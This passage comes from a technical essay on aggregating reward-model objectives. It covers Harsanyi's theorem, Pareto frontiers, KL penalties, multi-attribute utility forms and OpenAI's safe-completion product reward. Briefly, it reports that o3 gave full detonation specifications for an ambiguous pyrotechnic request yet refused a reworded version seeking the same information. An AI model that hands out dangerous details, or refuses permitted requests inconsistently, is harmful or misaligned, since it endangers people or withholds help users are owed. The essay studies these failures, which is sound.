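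Commenters objected that the weights may change whenever the options do. Suppose a developer always picks the policy with the highest product of the two expected scores, as the Nash bargaining solution does when failure to agree gives both sides zero. If the available policies are mixtures of two responses scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10), the product is highest at (5, 5), which maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. Now replace the first response with one that scores (5, 0). The product is highest at (2.5, 5), which maximizes a weighted sum only if the first objective has twice the weight of the second. The developer chose an efficient policy both times, but no single pair of weights makes both choices optimal.

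Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to this developer because the product rule violates independence. The rule ranks (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, since both products are zero, but ranks an even mixture of them above either. Under Harsanyi's premises, the same weights apply to every menu of options, whereas the hyperplane argument guarantees only that each menu has some weights, which may differ from one menu to another.

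Nisan accepted the objection and replied that someone with probabilities for the menus they might face could choose one plan for all of them, and a single set of weights would fit that plan. A commenter pointed out that those weights would still depend on the probabilities. The weaker argument may therefore be enough for a developer who trains one model on one fixed set of prompts. It gives no reason to keep the same weights for a larger model or a different set of prompts, because either change can alter the attainable set.

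### Whether weighted sums miss part of the frontier

Papers on training language models often claim that the sum fails at even this weaker task. Lu and colleagues write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex parts of the Pareto frontier. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) make the same claim.

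An invented example shows where the claim is right. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The third response has the highest total only if w is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, which is impossible. But neither of the other responses scores higher on both objectives, so among policies that always give the same response, the one that gives the third is efficient even though no weights select it.

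But a policy that gives each of the first two responses half the time has expected scores of (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. Once policies can randomise, (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier, so it doesn't matter that a weighted sum misses it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a general theorem, published in 2022 by a different Lu and co-authors, that varying the weights reaches every efficient policy when policies can randomise. The 2024 paper adds an example in which this fails for deterministic policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also treats the question separately for each class of policies.

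The claim can hold in GraphAllocBench, where an agent allocates a city's resources, because Jiang and colleagues run each trained policy without randomness. Language models, by contrast, usually sample their responses, and even a model that always gives its most likely response can mix across prompts. Given many prompts like the one above, it can give the first kind of response to half of them and the second kind to the rest, and average (5, 5).

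Some developers will still prefer a certain (4, 4) to a coin toss between a harmful answer and a useless one. They object to using expected scores, so changing the weights will not meet their objection. If the scores are vNM utilities, the coin toss is better for each objective separately. A developer who prefers the certain response must therefore deny that the scores are vNM utilities, or care about which combinations of scores occur.

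The weighted sum does make it hard to control the trade-off between objectives. In the example, equal weights give every mixture of the first two responses a total of 5, so (5, 5) ties with the rest, and any other weights select one of the two extremes. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each objective. (10, 0) falls short by 10 on one objective, while (5, 5) falls short by 5 on each, so with equal weights this method selects (5, 5).

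Training usually also limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. Suppose that only policies with KL( π ‖ π₀ ) at or below some budget B are available. The KL divergence is convex, which means that for two policies π and ρ and any mixing proportion p,

KL( pπ + (1 − p)ρ ‖ π₀ ) ≤ p·KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + (1 − p)·KL( ρ ‖ π₀ ).

If two policies are within the budget, so is their mixture. The attainable set therefore stays convex, and every efficient policy within the budget maximises some weighted sum.

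A KL penalty also makes the jumps between extremes more gradual. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out how the exponential formula for the best policy applies to a weighted total as well as to a single reward. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses with probability 1/3. With equal weights and β = 1, the best policy has expected scores of about (4.8, 4.8). Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 move it to about (6.8, 2.9). With β = 0.1, the same small change in weights moves it from about (5, 5) almost to (10, 0).

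These results concern idealised policies, which can assign any probabilities to responses. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their response probabilities. For a network that writes one word at a time to reproduce an even mixture of two others, its probabilities for the next word would have to depend on which of the two was more likely to have produced the text so far. There may be no setting of its parameters that does this exactly. The developer could keep both networks and choose between them at random for each prompt, which restores convexity but requires maintaining two models. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that a convergence theorem for problems with several payoffs does not directly cover neural policies trained with approximate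 value estimates, because the theorem assumes a convex target and exact best responses.

The attainable set of a real network may therefore have gaps, but Lu and colleagues' argument does not establish this. They point out that expected scores are a non-convex function of the network's parameters. Suppose one parameter θ gives the response scoring (10, 0) a probability of σ(θ), and the response scoring (0, 10) gets the rest. Each expected score is then a non-convex function of θ, yet the attainable vectors form a straight line segment with no gaps.

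Their experiments do not establish it either. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared their methods with only three settings of fixed weights. In the accuracy-focused setting with one training algorithm, their first method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut average length from 701 tokens to 619. In the balanced setting, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. This method multiplies the whole weighted total by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the frontier found so far. Because the proportions between the weights stay the same, the gains must come from more effective training and not from trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach. Their second method changes the proportions and also beat the fixed settings, but a comparison with three settings cannot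 show what other weights or longer training would have achieved.

### The KL penalty and independence

The KL penalty keeps the attainable set convex when it acts as a budget, but it conflicts with Harsanyi's premises when it is part of the objective. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with the same score on every reward model and a weighted total of zero, and that the starting model gives each half the time. A policy that always gives A, or always gives B, has a KL divergence from the starting model of log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, the penalised objective is about −0.69 for each of these policies and 0 for a policy that gives each response half the time.

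Independence requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as either of them, and here the mixture is better. The expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, but the penalty is strictly convex, so the penalty for a mixture of two different policies is always smaller than the average of their penalties. The example also violates Pareto indifference, because all three policies have the same expected score on every reward model. Treating the penalty as one more reward would not fix this, because its value for a given response changes with the policy.

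How much this matters depends on the penalty's purpose. If it is only meant to prevent reward hacking, the weighted sum R can still represent the developer's goal, and the penalty limits how far training pursues it. The theorem then applies to R alone. Some developers may value closeness to the starting model for its own sake, for example because it keeps the answers varied. Their goal violates the vNM axioms, so Harsanyi's theorem gives them no reason to write it as a sum. If β is zero, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the objective is linear in the policy and no longer conflicts with the axioms.

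## Whether objectives can be judged separately

With the KL penalty set aside, Pareto indifference is the premise a developer has most reason to doubt. Harsanyi's theorem is about separate people, but helpfulness and safety are properties of the same response. How much a developer values one may depend on how much of the other the response has. If so, no weighted sum of the two matches the developer's goal.

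### What Pareto indifference rules out

In a lottery over responses, the marginal distribution of helpfulness is the probability of each helpfulness score, ignoring safety. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, a survey for management scientists, discusses the assumption that two lotteries are equally good whenever they have the same marginal distribution on every objective. Decision theorists call this additive independence. Pareto indifference implies it, because lotteries with the same marginal distributions also have the same average score on every objective.

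Fishburn's counterexample has two lotteries over your dinners on the next two nights. The first gives you steak both nights or lobster both nights, with equal chances. The second gives you steak one night and lobster the other, in random order. On each night, both lotteries offer an even chance of either dish, but someone who enjoys variety prefers the second. Fishburn concludes that additive independence is only a simplifying assumption, and that no common-sense argument supports it in every situation.

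For two objectives, the coin-toss argument that illustrated Harsanyi's theorem also shows what this assumption does to a utility function. Write the scores of a response as a pair (h, s), with helpfulness first and safety second, each between 0 and 1, and set the developer's utility u(0, 0) to zero. An even chance of (h, s) or (0, 0) has the same marginal distributions as an even chance of (h, 0) or (0, s). Additive independence therefore gives

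u(h, s) = u(h, 0) + u(0, s),

which is a function of helpfulness plus a function of safety. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn had proved the general result in 1965 for any number of attributes, provided that every combination of levels is possible. He also observed that most procedures for rating people and products depend on this independence, often without stating it.

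The proviso about combinations matters here. If no response to a bomb-making prompt could be both detailed and safe, the combination (1, 1) would be missing, and some weighted sum plus a constant would fit any utilities for the other three. The sum may still fail to fit overall, because the same weights also have to work for prompts where (1, 1) is available.

Additive independence leaves the shape of the two functions open, but Pareto indifference requires both to be straight lines because it depends only on average scores. A response certain to score (h, 0) has the same averages as a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability h and (0, 0) otherwise, so u(h, 0) = h·u(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to safety, so the developer is not averse to risk in either score.

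Fishburn retells an argument of Daniel Bernoulli's from 1738 about why someone might reject this. A merchant's ship has nine chances in ten of arriving. Uninsured, he gains $10,000 or loses $50,000, averaging a $4,000 gain. Insured, he gains $6,000 or loses $24,000, averaging a $3,000 gain. Bernoulli thought the merchant could sensibly buy the insurance, because a large loss can hurt more than its size in dollars suggests. A developer may feel the same about safety, and prefer a policy whose answers all score 0.9 to one that gives nine perfectly safe answers and then a catastrophic one, even though the average scores are equal. If the safety score were a vNM utility, it would already include the developer's aversion to the catastrophe, just as the merchant's utilities, unlike the dollar amounts, include his aversion to a large loss.

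### Two lotteries with equal averages

Changing a score can account for aversion to risk in that score, but a preference about which scores occur together is harder to accommodate. Lottery 1 gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and Lottery 2 gives an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). These are the two coin tosses from the earlier four-response example, and every weighted sum ranks them equally.

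Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, tested Harsanyi's condition with the same pair of lotteries, but with two people in place of the two objectives. In one lottery the two people always end up equally well off, and in the other they never do. He thought a decision maker would often have good reason to prefer one lottery to the other, and called the condition "fairly strong". Fairness explains such a preference when the lotteries affect people, but it has no counterpart for helpfulness and safety.

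One reason to prefer Lottery 1 is that detailed help makes an unsafe answer more dangerous. Working bomb-making instructions can kill people, while faulty ones may do little damage. Lottery 2 produces working instructions half the time, and Lottery 1 never does.

Other cases favour Lottery 2. A user may tolerate a correct answer in an insulting tone, or a polite but useless answer, but abandon the product after an answer that is both insulting and useless. For a developer worried about losing that user, a double failure is worse than two separate failures, and only Lottery 1 can produce a double failure.

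There is also a case for indifference, because a developer who counts total help and total harm over millions of conversations gets the same totals from both lotteries, whether or not the help and harm occur in the same conversation. This developer can also answer the argument about bombs by saying that if the useless instructions do little damage, their safety score should not be zero. That answer is sound, and it makes the example more an objection to the scores than to adding them. But it doesn't address the case of the insulted user, whose reaction depends on both properties at once.

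### Forms that allow interactions

Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, works out what form a utility function can take when additive independence fails. Its central condition, utility independence, is weaker than additive independence. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines an attribute as utility independent of the others if preferences among lotteries over that attribute, with the others held fixed, do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Helpfulness meets this condition if a developer ranks gambles on it the same way whether safety is fixed at 0.3, 1 or any other level.

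When the condition holds in both directions, the utility takes a form that Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, gives in his summary of the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa:

u(h, s) = a·f(h) + b·g(s) + (1 − a − b)·f(h)·g(s).

Here f and g run from 0 to 1, u(1, 1) = 1, a is the utility of (1, 0) and b is the utility of (0, 1). Lottery 1 then has an expected utility of 1/2, and Lottery 2 has an expected utility of (a + b)/2. If a + b = 1, the last term is zero and the form is additive. The objectives are complements for a developer who prefers Lottery 1, because a + b is then below 1, and partial substitutes for a developer who prefers Lottery 2, because a + b is then above 1.

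With n objectives, there are three standard forms.

| Form | Sufficient condition | Scaling constants |
|---|---|---|
| Multilinear: a term for each objective and for each product of two or more | Each objective is utility independent of all the others | 2ⁿ, two of them arbitrary |
| Multiplicative: 1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁·u₁) × … × (1 + k·kₙ·uₙ) | For three or more objectives, one is utility independent of the rest, and its trade-off with each other objective does not depend on the remaining ones | k₁ to kₙ, which determine k |
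| Additive: u = k₁·u₁ + … + kₙ·uₙ | Additive independence | k₁ to kₙ, which add up to one |

The condition in the second row gives the additive form if the constants add up to one and the multiplicative form otherwise. Even the most demanding form, the multilinear, has been used in practice. Keeney describes a study in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers found that a multilinear function with eight constants satisfactorily predicted the pilots' choices between forty pairs of situations. Keeney (1974) writes in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* that decision makers can check the conditions for the multiplicative form themselves, since each involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery over one.

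Kirkwood applied this theory to Harsanyi's problem, and so did *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975). Kirkwood keeps expected utility but replaces Pareto indifference with the weaker requirement that, if everyone else's utility is fixed, the group ranks lotteries by the remaining person's expected utility. This makes f and g straight lines but permits products. For a developer, it gives u = a·h + b·s + (1 − a − b)·h·s. The plain product h·s, where a and b are both zero, is only a limiting case because the developer stops caring about helpfulness when safety is zero.

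Multiplying scores causes problems when they are unbounded, as raw reward-model scores are. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, prove that if a utility of one of these three forms is unbounded above and below, either it is additive or preferences over some attribute reverse. With two objectives, an extra point of helpfulness adds a + (1 − a − b)·s, where s is the score on the other objective. Unless the form is additive, this amount is negative for some values of s. Multiplying raw scores can also turn two failures into a success, since −3 times −3 is 9. Anyone multiplying scores has to confine them to a non-negative range first, whereas addition works on any range.

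### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of training on a product of rewards, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI's summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks what current, battery and wiring are needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user could be preparing a firework display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, trained the earlier way, supplied the full specifications. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and directed the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data. When the researchers reworded the request to sound more suspicious, o3 refused outright, although the request was for the same information.

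Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the response complies fully with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does well at either carrying out the task directly or serving the user's wider goals and well-being indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is r = h·s.

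This reward is compatible with expected utility theory. Each response has one number, and the policy's value is the average of those numbers, so the ranking of policies satisfies all four axioms. (A developer who multiplied the two averages instead would violate independence, as in the bargaining example.) But the product breaks Pareto indifference by favouring Lottery 1. In general,

E[h·s] = E[h]·E[s] + Cov(h, s),

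where the covariance is positive if helpfulness and safety tend to occur together. A developer can therefore train on the product without being irrational in Harsanyi's sense, provided that they care about this covariance.

When the reward is the product of helpfulness and safety, greater helpfulness raises the reward even for an unsafe answer. With safety fixed at 0.2, raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 1 doubles the reward, from 0.1 to 0.2. The safety score therefore has to fall when detail makes an answer more dangerous, and OpenAI's policy is written to make that happen. Graders consider whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The product also doesn't set a strict limit on unsafe answers. A very helpful answer with a borderline violation, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, gets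 a reward of 0.45, while a curt refusal scoring 0.2 and 1 gets 0.2. A gated reward, which is zero below a safety threshold, could rank the refusal higher.

The product is also closer to a sum than it looks:

h·s = (h + s − 1) + (1 − h)·(1 − s).

The last term is zero whenever either score equals 1, so the product ranks all lotteries over such responses the same way an equally weighted sum does. The two rewards differ only on responses that fall short on both objectives, which the product penalizes less. If a policy is almost always safe, the choice between them should make little difference.

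Yuan and colleagues evaluated the method in two comparisons. The first was a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, both trained with a setup like that of o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. The second compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, and sampled four responses to each. A reasoning model labelled every response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

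In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe answers were a little more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a full point more helpful on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful for every kind of intent.

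Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, the two models were equally safe, but the one given safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful.

Yuan and colleagues then gave 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour to human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy.

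| Human review | Share of responses rated safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Production: o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Production: GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

These comparisons are good evidence that safe-completion training beats refusal training, but not that multiplying beats adding, because neither included a weighted sum. Even in the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, and its helpfulness score included credit for safe alternatives. That credit could account for much of the gain on malicious prompts, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal 1, an answer with safety advice 2 and one with useful alternatives 3. A weighted sum that rewarded alternatives would probably have raised the ratings too. Isolating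 the effect of multiplication would require training two models on the same h and s, one with the product and one with a well-chosen weighted sum.

The result of such a test also depends on the measure. Multiplying OpenAI's two figures, the share of safe responses and the average helpfulness of those responses, gives the average helpfulness of all responses with unsafe ones counted as zero. This measure is itself a product of the two objectives, so it would favour a model trained on the product.

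### Redefining the objectives

A defender of the weighted sum can accept that objectives interact and argue that the list of objectives is incomplete. Suppose the developer adds a third objective, help given safely, with the score h·s. Lottery 1 averages 0.5 on this objective and Lottery 2 averages zero. The lotteries no longer have equal averages on every objective, so Pareto indifference allows the developer to prefer Lottery 1. The utility a·h + b·s + c·h·s is now a weighted sum of three scores.

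This reply is less useful than it seems because it always succeeds. Any utility function is a weighted sum of some list of objectives, since the list can include the function itself. Harsanyi's theorem provides no way to choose the list. A redefinition is informative only if someone can score the new objective without first deciding how much help is worth how much harm.

Safety passes this test if it is defined as the amount of harm a response is likely to cause, because an expert can estimate that harm without any view on the value of helpfulness. Bomb-making instructions that do not work might then score 0.8 instead of 0. Lottery 1 would average 0.9 on safety and Lottery 2 would still average 0.5, so preferring Lottery 1 would no longer conflict with a weighted sum.

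The value of doing well on one objective can still depend on another. Suppose a fraudster asks for a phishing email, and two drafts would deceive equally many people, but one follows the fraudster's style instructions much more closely. Many developers would give no credit for that, although they would value the same care in a letter of condolence. They could redefine helpfulness as help toward legitimate ends, but annotators would then have to judge whether the user's purpose is legitimate, which is a large part of judging safety. Each such redefinition makes the separate score more like an overall verdict and loses some of the advantage of asking annotators one simple question at a time.

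Rescaling each score separately does not break the tie between the two lotteries. If the combined reward is F(h) + G(s), its average depends only on the marginal distributions of h and s, whatever F and G are. This includes the log-sigmoid and Inada-style transformations that other researchers apply to each score before adding.

Taking logarithms turns the product of helpfulness and safety into a sum, since log(h·s) = log h + log s. This sum ranks single responses in the same order as the product, but it can rank lotteries differently. With safety fixed at 1, an even chance of helpfulness 1 or 0.1 has a higher average product than a guaranteed 0.5 (0.55 against 0.5), but a lower average logarithm (−1.15 against −0.69). A developer who switches from the product to the sum of logarithms therefore changes their attitude to risk.

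### Comparing whole responses

Some critics would give up separate scores. They rely on the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between values and the options that have them. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Justice and mercy may be an example. A just act and a merciful act can still be compared, because one can be better than the other with respect to some wider consideration, such as the legitimacy of a state. Similarly, a helpfulness score of 3 and a harmfulness score of 2 may have no common scale, yet a refusal can clearly be better for humanity than a working bomb recipe. On this view, annotators should compare whole responses with respect to that wider consideration, and developers should train one reward model on those comparisons.

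Comparing whole responses would let the reward model learn interactions that no weighted sum can represent, and nobody would have to choose weights. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't count against this approach, since it also starts from an overall preference. Separate scores can still be useful when objectives are incommensurable. If overall preferences satisfied Pareto indifference, there would be weights that summarised them correctly, even if helpfulness and safety had no common unit beforehand. The case for whole comparisons is strongest where interactions are large.

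Whole comparisons also have drawbacks. The developer loses the advantages of separate reward models, and annotators must know enough to weigh everything at once, which is hard when a response contains both useful chemistry and a subtle hazard. OpenAI used whole comparisons for evaluation, where these drawbacks are smaller. Besides rating safety and helpfulness, its reviewers picked the response that better balanced the two, and they tended to prefer the safe-completion models.

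A developer could collect both kinds of judgement and test whether adding the product h·s as a term improves predictions of which whole response annotators prefer. An improvement would be evidence against a plain sum of the two scores. It would not show how the developer should rank lotteries, because annotators choose between single responses, and the product and the sum of logarithms rank single responses in the same order.

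## Whether reward-model scores are the utilities in the theorem

Even if helpfulness and safety do not interact, Harsanyi's theorem supports adding scores only if each score is a vNM utility. Economists have argued since the 1970s about a similar assumption in Harsanyi's own work. He believed his theorem vindicated utilitarianism, the view that social welfare is the sum of everyone's well-being. His critics replied that he had proved a result about choices between gambles, not about well-being.

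### The dispute over Harsanyi's utilities

Suppose a woman regards a salary of $50,000 as just as good as an even chance of $30,000 or $100,000. Her vNM utility for $50,000 is then halfway between her utilities for the other two. But a rise from $30,000 to $50,000 may not improve her life as much as a rise from $50,000 to $100,000, because she may dislike risk. Amartya Sen made this objection in 1976 and 1977. He accepted that vNM utilities help to predict choices under uncertainty, but saw "no obligation" to use them whenever the subject is welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes him as writing that Harsanyi's result yields "only linearity".

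John Weymark, another economist, argued in 1991 that even the formula's linearity depends on which numbers are used to represent the preferences. Suppose that u₀(L) = u₁(L) + u₂(L) for every lottery L, and replace each expected utility by its exponential, vᵢ(L) = e^(uᵢ(L)). The new numbers rank the lotteries exactly as the old ones did, but now v₀(L) = v₁(L)·v₂(L). The same preferences can therefore be written as a sum or a product, and Weymark concluded that "no significance should be attached to the linearity or non-linearity" of the formula. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety is different because it multiplies the scores of each response before averaging, which changes the ranking of lotteries.

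Harsanyi answered that anyone who accepts his axioms has to choose as a utilitarian would, and that refusing to call the utilities welfare was a "camouflage operation". Greaves gives a more careful version of this reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). Whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another depends on whether "big" refers to width, the area of a face or volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. She argues, tentatively, that "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but their usage did not fix a single numerical scale. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to stipulate one, his theorem supports a weighted form of utilitarianism on that scale, and there is no further fact about whether vNM utilities "really" measure well-being.

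Fleurbaey and Mongin reply to Sen differently. They assume that welfare has its own scale, and that the sum of people's welfare on this scale correctly ranks riskless outcomes. They also assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. From this they prove that the welfare numbers must be vNM utilities. Greaves objects that the proof needs the word "welfare" to have a definite meaning apart from gambles, and she thinks it never had one.

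### A score already has a scale

Greaves's defence of Harsanyi does not help a developer. The word "well-being" may lack a definite scale, but a reward model outputs definite numbers, and stipulating that "helpfulness" means a vNM utility does not turn those numbers into vNM utilities. The developer needs to know how the scores are related to the utilities in the theorem, not whether vNM utilities measure something deeper, such as welfare.

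If a score is an affine function of the utility u, such as 2u + 3, adding scores causes no problem, because adjusting the weight makes up for the change of unit. If the relation is curved, the theorem supports adding the utilities but not the scores. Consider two hypothetical reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, whose scores run from 0 to 9. Judging by helpfulness alone, the developer thinks a response that scores 4 is exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a 9 and a one-third chance of a 0. The gamble's average score is 6, so the scores are not vNM utilities. The judgement fits a utility equal to the square root of the score, since √4 is two-thirds of √9. Suppose that this relation holds at every score for both models, and that the two utilities have equal weight.

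| Response | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Sum of scores | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A has the higher sum of scores, but B has the higher sum of utilities. The developer could correct this by lowering the weight on helpfulness below 4/9, so that A's weighted total falls below 4. But suppose a third response, C, scores 0 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. Its utilities also add up to 3, so it should rank below B as well, which requires a weight on harmlessness below 4/9. The weights add up to one, so they cannot both be below 4/9, and no weighted sum of these scores ranks B above both A and C.

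The sum of scores also fails when policies can randomise. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has an average score of 4.5 on each objective, higher than B's 4. But its average utility on each is 1.5, lower than B's 2. Training on the scores would therefore move the policy away from B and make it worse on both objectives.

### What comparison data fix

Whether real scores are distorted in this way depends on the data behind them. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and annotators prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability p, then

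r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Unlimited comparisons would determine all the score differences between responses to a given prompt, leaving unknown only an added constant that doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks those responses. A greater problem is that the differences measure how reliably annotators pick one response over another, not how much better it is.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, and 99% of annotators choose the clean one, so it scores 4.6 points higher. Another answer is rewritten around a worked example. Three-quarters of annotators find the new version far more useful and a quarter find it distracting, so it scores 1.1 points higher than the original. The scores make correcting the typo worth about four times as much as adding the example, because almost everyone agrees about the typo.

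Greaves raises a similar concern about measuring happiness by counting the distinct levels between two states. Ten steps near the top of the scale may not matter as much as ten steps near the bottom. Wang and colleagues apply the point to Bradley–Terry scores, which they say "don't automatically correspond to utilities". Raising a response's chance of beating a good reference answer from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to its score, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, though a reader might hardly notice the first improvement.

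The spacing of the scores also depends on the assumed pattern of annotators' errors. The Bradley–Terry model uses the sigmoid function, but a developer could use the cumulative normal distribution instead. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C about 88% of the time, and the normal model implies about 89%, a difference that would take a lot of data to detect. The scores differ noticeably, though, when one option almost always wins. If a lead that wins 73% of comparisons counts as one point, a lead that wins 99% counts as 4.6 points under the Bradley–Terry model and 3.8 under the normal model.

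The unit of a reward model's scores depends on how consistent the annotators are. Suppose they choose according to a true value u plus random error, so that they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p = σ( (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) / k ), where a larger k means more error. The fitted score is then u/k plus a constant, so halving the errors doubles every difference in scores. If k is the same for all prompts, the developer can compensate by adjusting the weight. But if annotators judge harmlessness less consistently for chemistry answers than for cooking answers, the same difference in harmlessness produces a smaller difference in scores on chemistry prompts, and fixed weights give harmlessness too little influence on those prompts.

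Above all, comparison data contain no choices between lotteries, which are what define a vNM utility. One way to close the gap is to assume that differences in scores also govern gambles. For four responses, an even chance of x or y would be at least as good as an even chance of z or w exactly when

r(x) − r(z) ≥ r(w) − r(y).

Fleurbaey and Mongin call this kind of assumption question-begging when it is made about people, because it asserts that the two scales agree. For reward models, it can at least be tested. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 3, 2 and 0 for helpfulness. If the scores are utilities, someone who cares only about helpfulness should prefer the response that scored 2 to an even chance of the other two, which averages 1.5. If people asked to judge by helpfulness alone consistently preferred the gamble, that would be evidence against treating the scores as utilities.

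### When a curved function is needed

Harsanyi's is not the only theorem that leads to a sum. Pitis compares it with a family of results based on axioms from the economist Gérard Debreu, which machine learning papers occasionally cite. With weights added, they say that the combined value of an option has the form

V(L) = w₁·m(V₁(L)) + … + wₙ·m(Vₙ(L)),

where Vᵢ(L) is the option's value for component i and m is an increasing function, such as a power. Pitis points out that once Harsanyi's theorem also has a condition that makes the weights positive, the only remaining difference is m. If all the values are vNM utilities, m has to be linear. If m is curved, they cannot all be vNM utilities.

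In the example with responses A, B and C, m is the square root. A developer who knows only that the scores rank responses correctly on each objective can appeal at most to a theorem like Debreu's. Such a theorem supports adding some function of the scores, and the plain sum is only one possibility.

Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof suggests a way to check the plain sum without asking anyone about gambles. Suppose that r₁ + r₂ correctly ranks all individual responses, with any weights already included in the scores. Suppose also that Harsanyi's premises hold for some vNM utilities that rank responses in the same order as the scores do on each objective. The combined utility is then an increasing function f of r₁ + r₂. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of the component utilities, each of which is a function of one score. So, for all available scores s and t,

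f(s + t) = f₁(s) + f₂(t).

If s rises by h and t falls by h, the left side does not change, and therefore

f₁(s + h) − f₁(s) = f₂(t) − f₂(t − h).

The right side does not depend on s, so a step of size h adds the same amount to f₁ wherever it starts. If f₁ is continuous, it must be a straight line, and the same reasoning applies to f₂. The scores are then vNM utilities up to a change of unit and zero point. The argument requires the two scores to vary independently over a reasonable range.

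A developer could therefore collect overall verdicts on responses and test whether curved functions of the separate scores predict those verdicts better than the plain sum does. The developer in the example would find that they do, since B ranks above both A and C. If the plain sum predicted best across a wide range of responses, that would be good evidence that the scores are utilities, provided that Harsanyi's premises hold. But this check can't justify adding the scores before the test is run, because it relies on finding that the sum ranks responses correctly.

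### An argument from the arbitrary constants

The best argument for adding scores without first showing that they are utilities starts from the fact that a model fits comparison data equally well if a constant is added to all its scores for a prompt. The choice between two responses should not depend on these constants.

Let a and b be the score vectors of two responses, with one entry per objective. The requirement is that a ≽ b exactly when a + c ≽ b + c, for every vector of constants c. Suppose the ranking is also complete, transitive, continuous (a small enough change in scores never overturns a strict ranking) and monotone. Monotone means that a response with scores at least as high on every objective ranks at least as high, and one with higher scores on every objective ranks strictly higher. Any ranking that meets these conditions orders responses by a weighted sum of their scores.

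Suppose, for example, that the two objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, and that (2, 0) ties with (0, 3), so two points of helpfulness make up for three of harmlessness. Adding (2, 0) to both shows that (4, 0) ties with (2, 3), and adding (0, 3) to both shows that (2, 3) ties with (0, 6), so the rate of exchange is the same everywhere.

For the general proof, let P be the set of vectors d with d ≽ 0. Subtracting b from both options does not affect the ranking, so a ≽ b exactly when a − b is in P. If d and e are in P, then d + e ≽ e ≽ 0, so d + e is in P. Half of any member d is also in P. Otherwise 0 ≻ d/2, and adding d/2 to both sides gives d/2 ≻ d, so 0 ≻ d, which contradicts d ≽ 0. P therefore contains the midpoint of any two of its members and, by continuity, the whole line segment between them. It also contains every positive multiple of each member.

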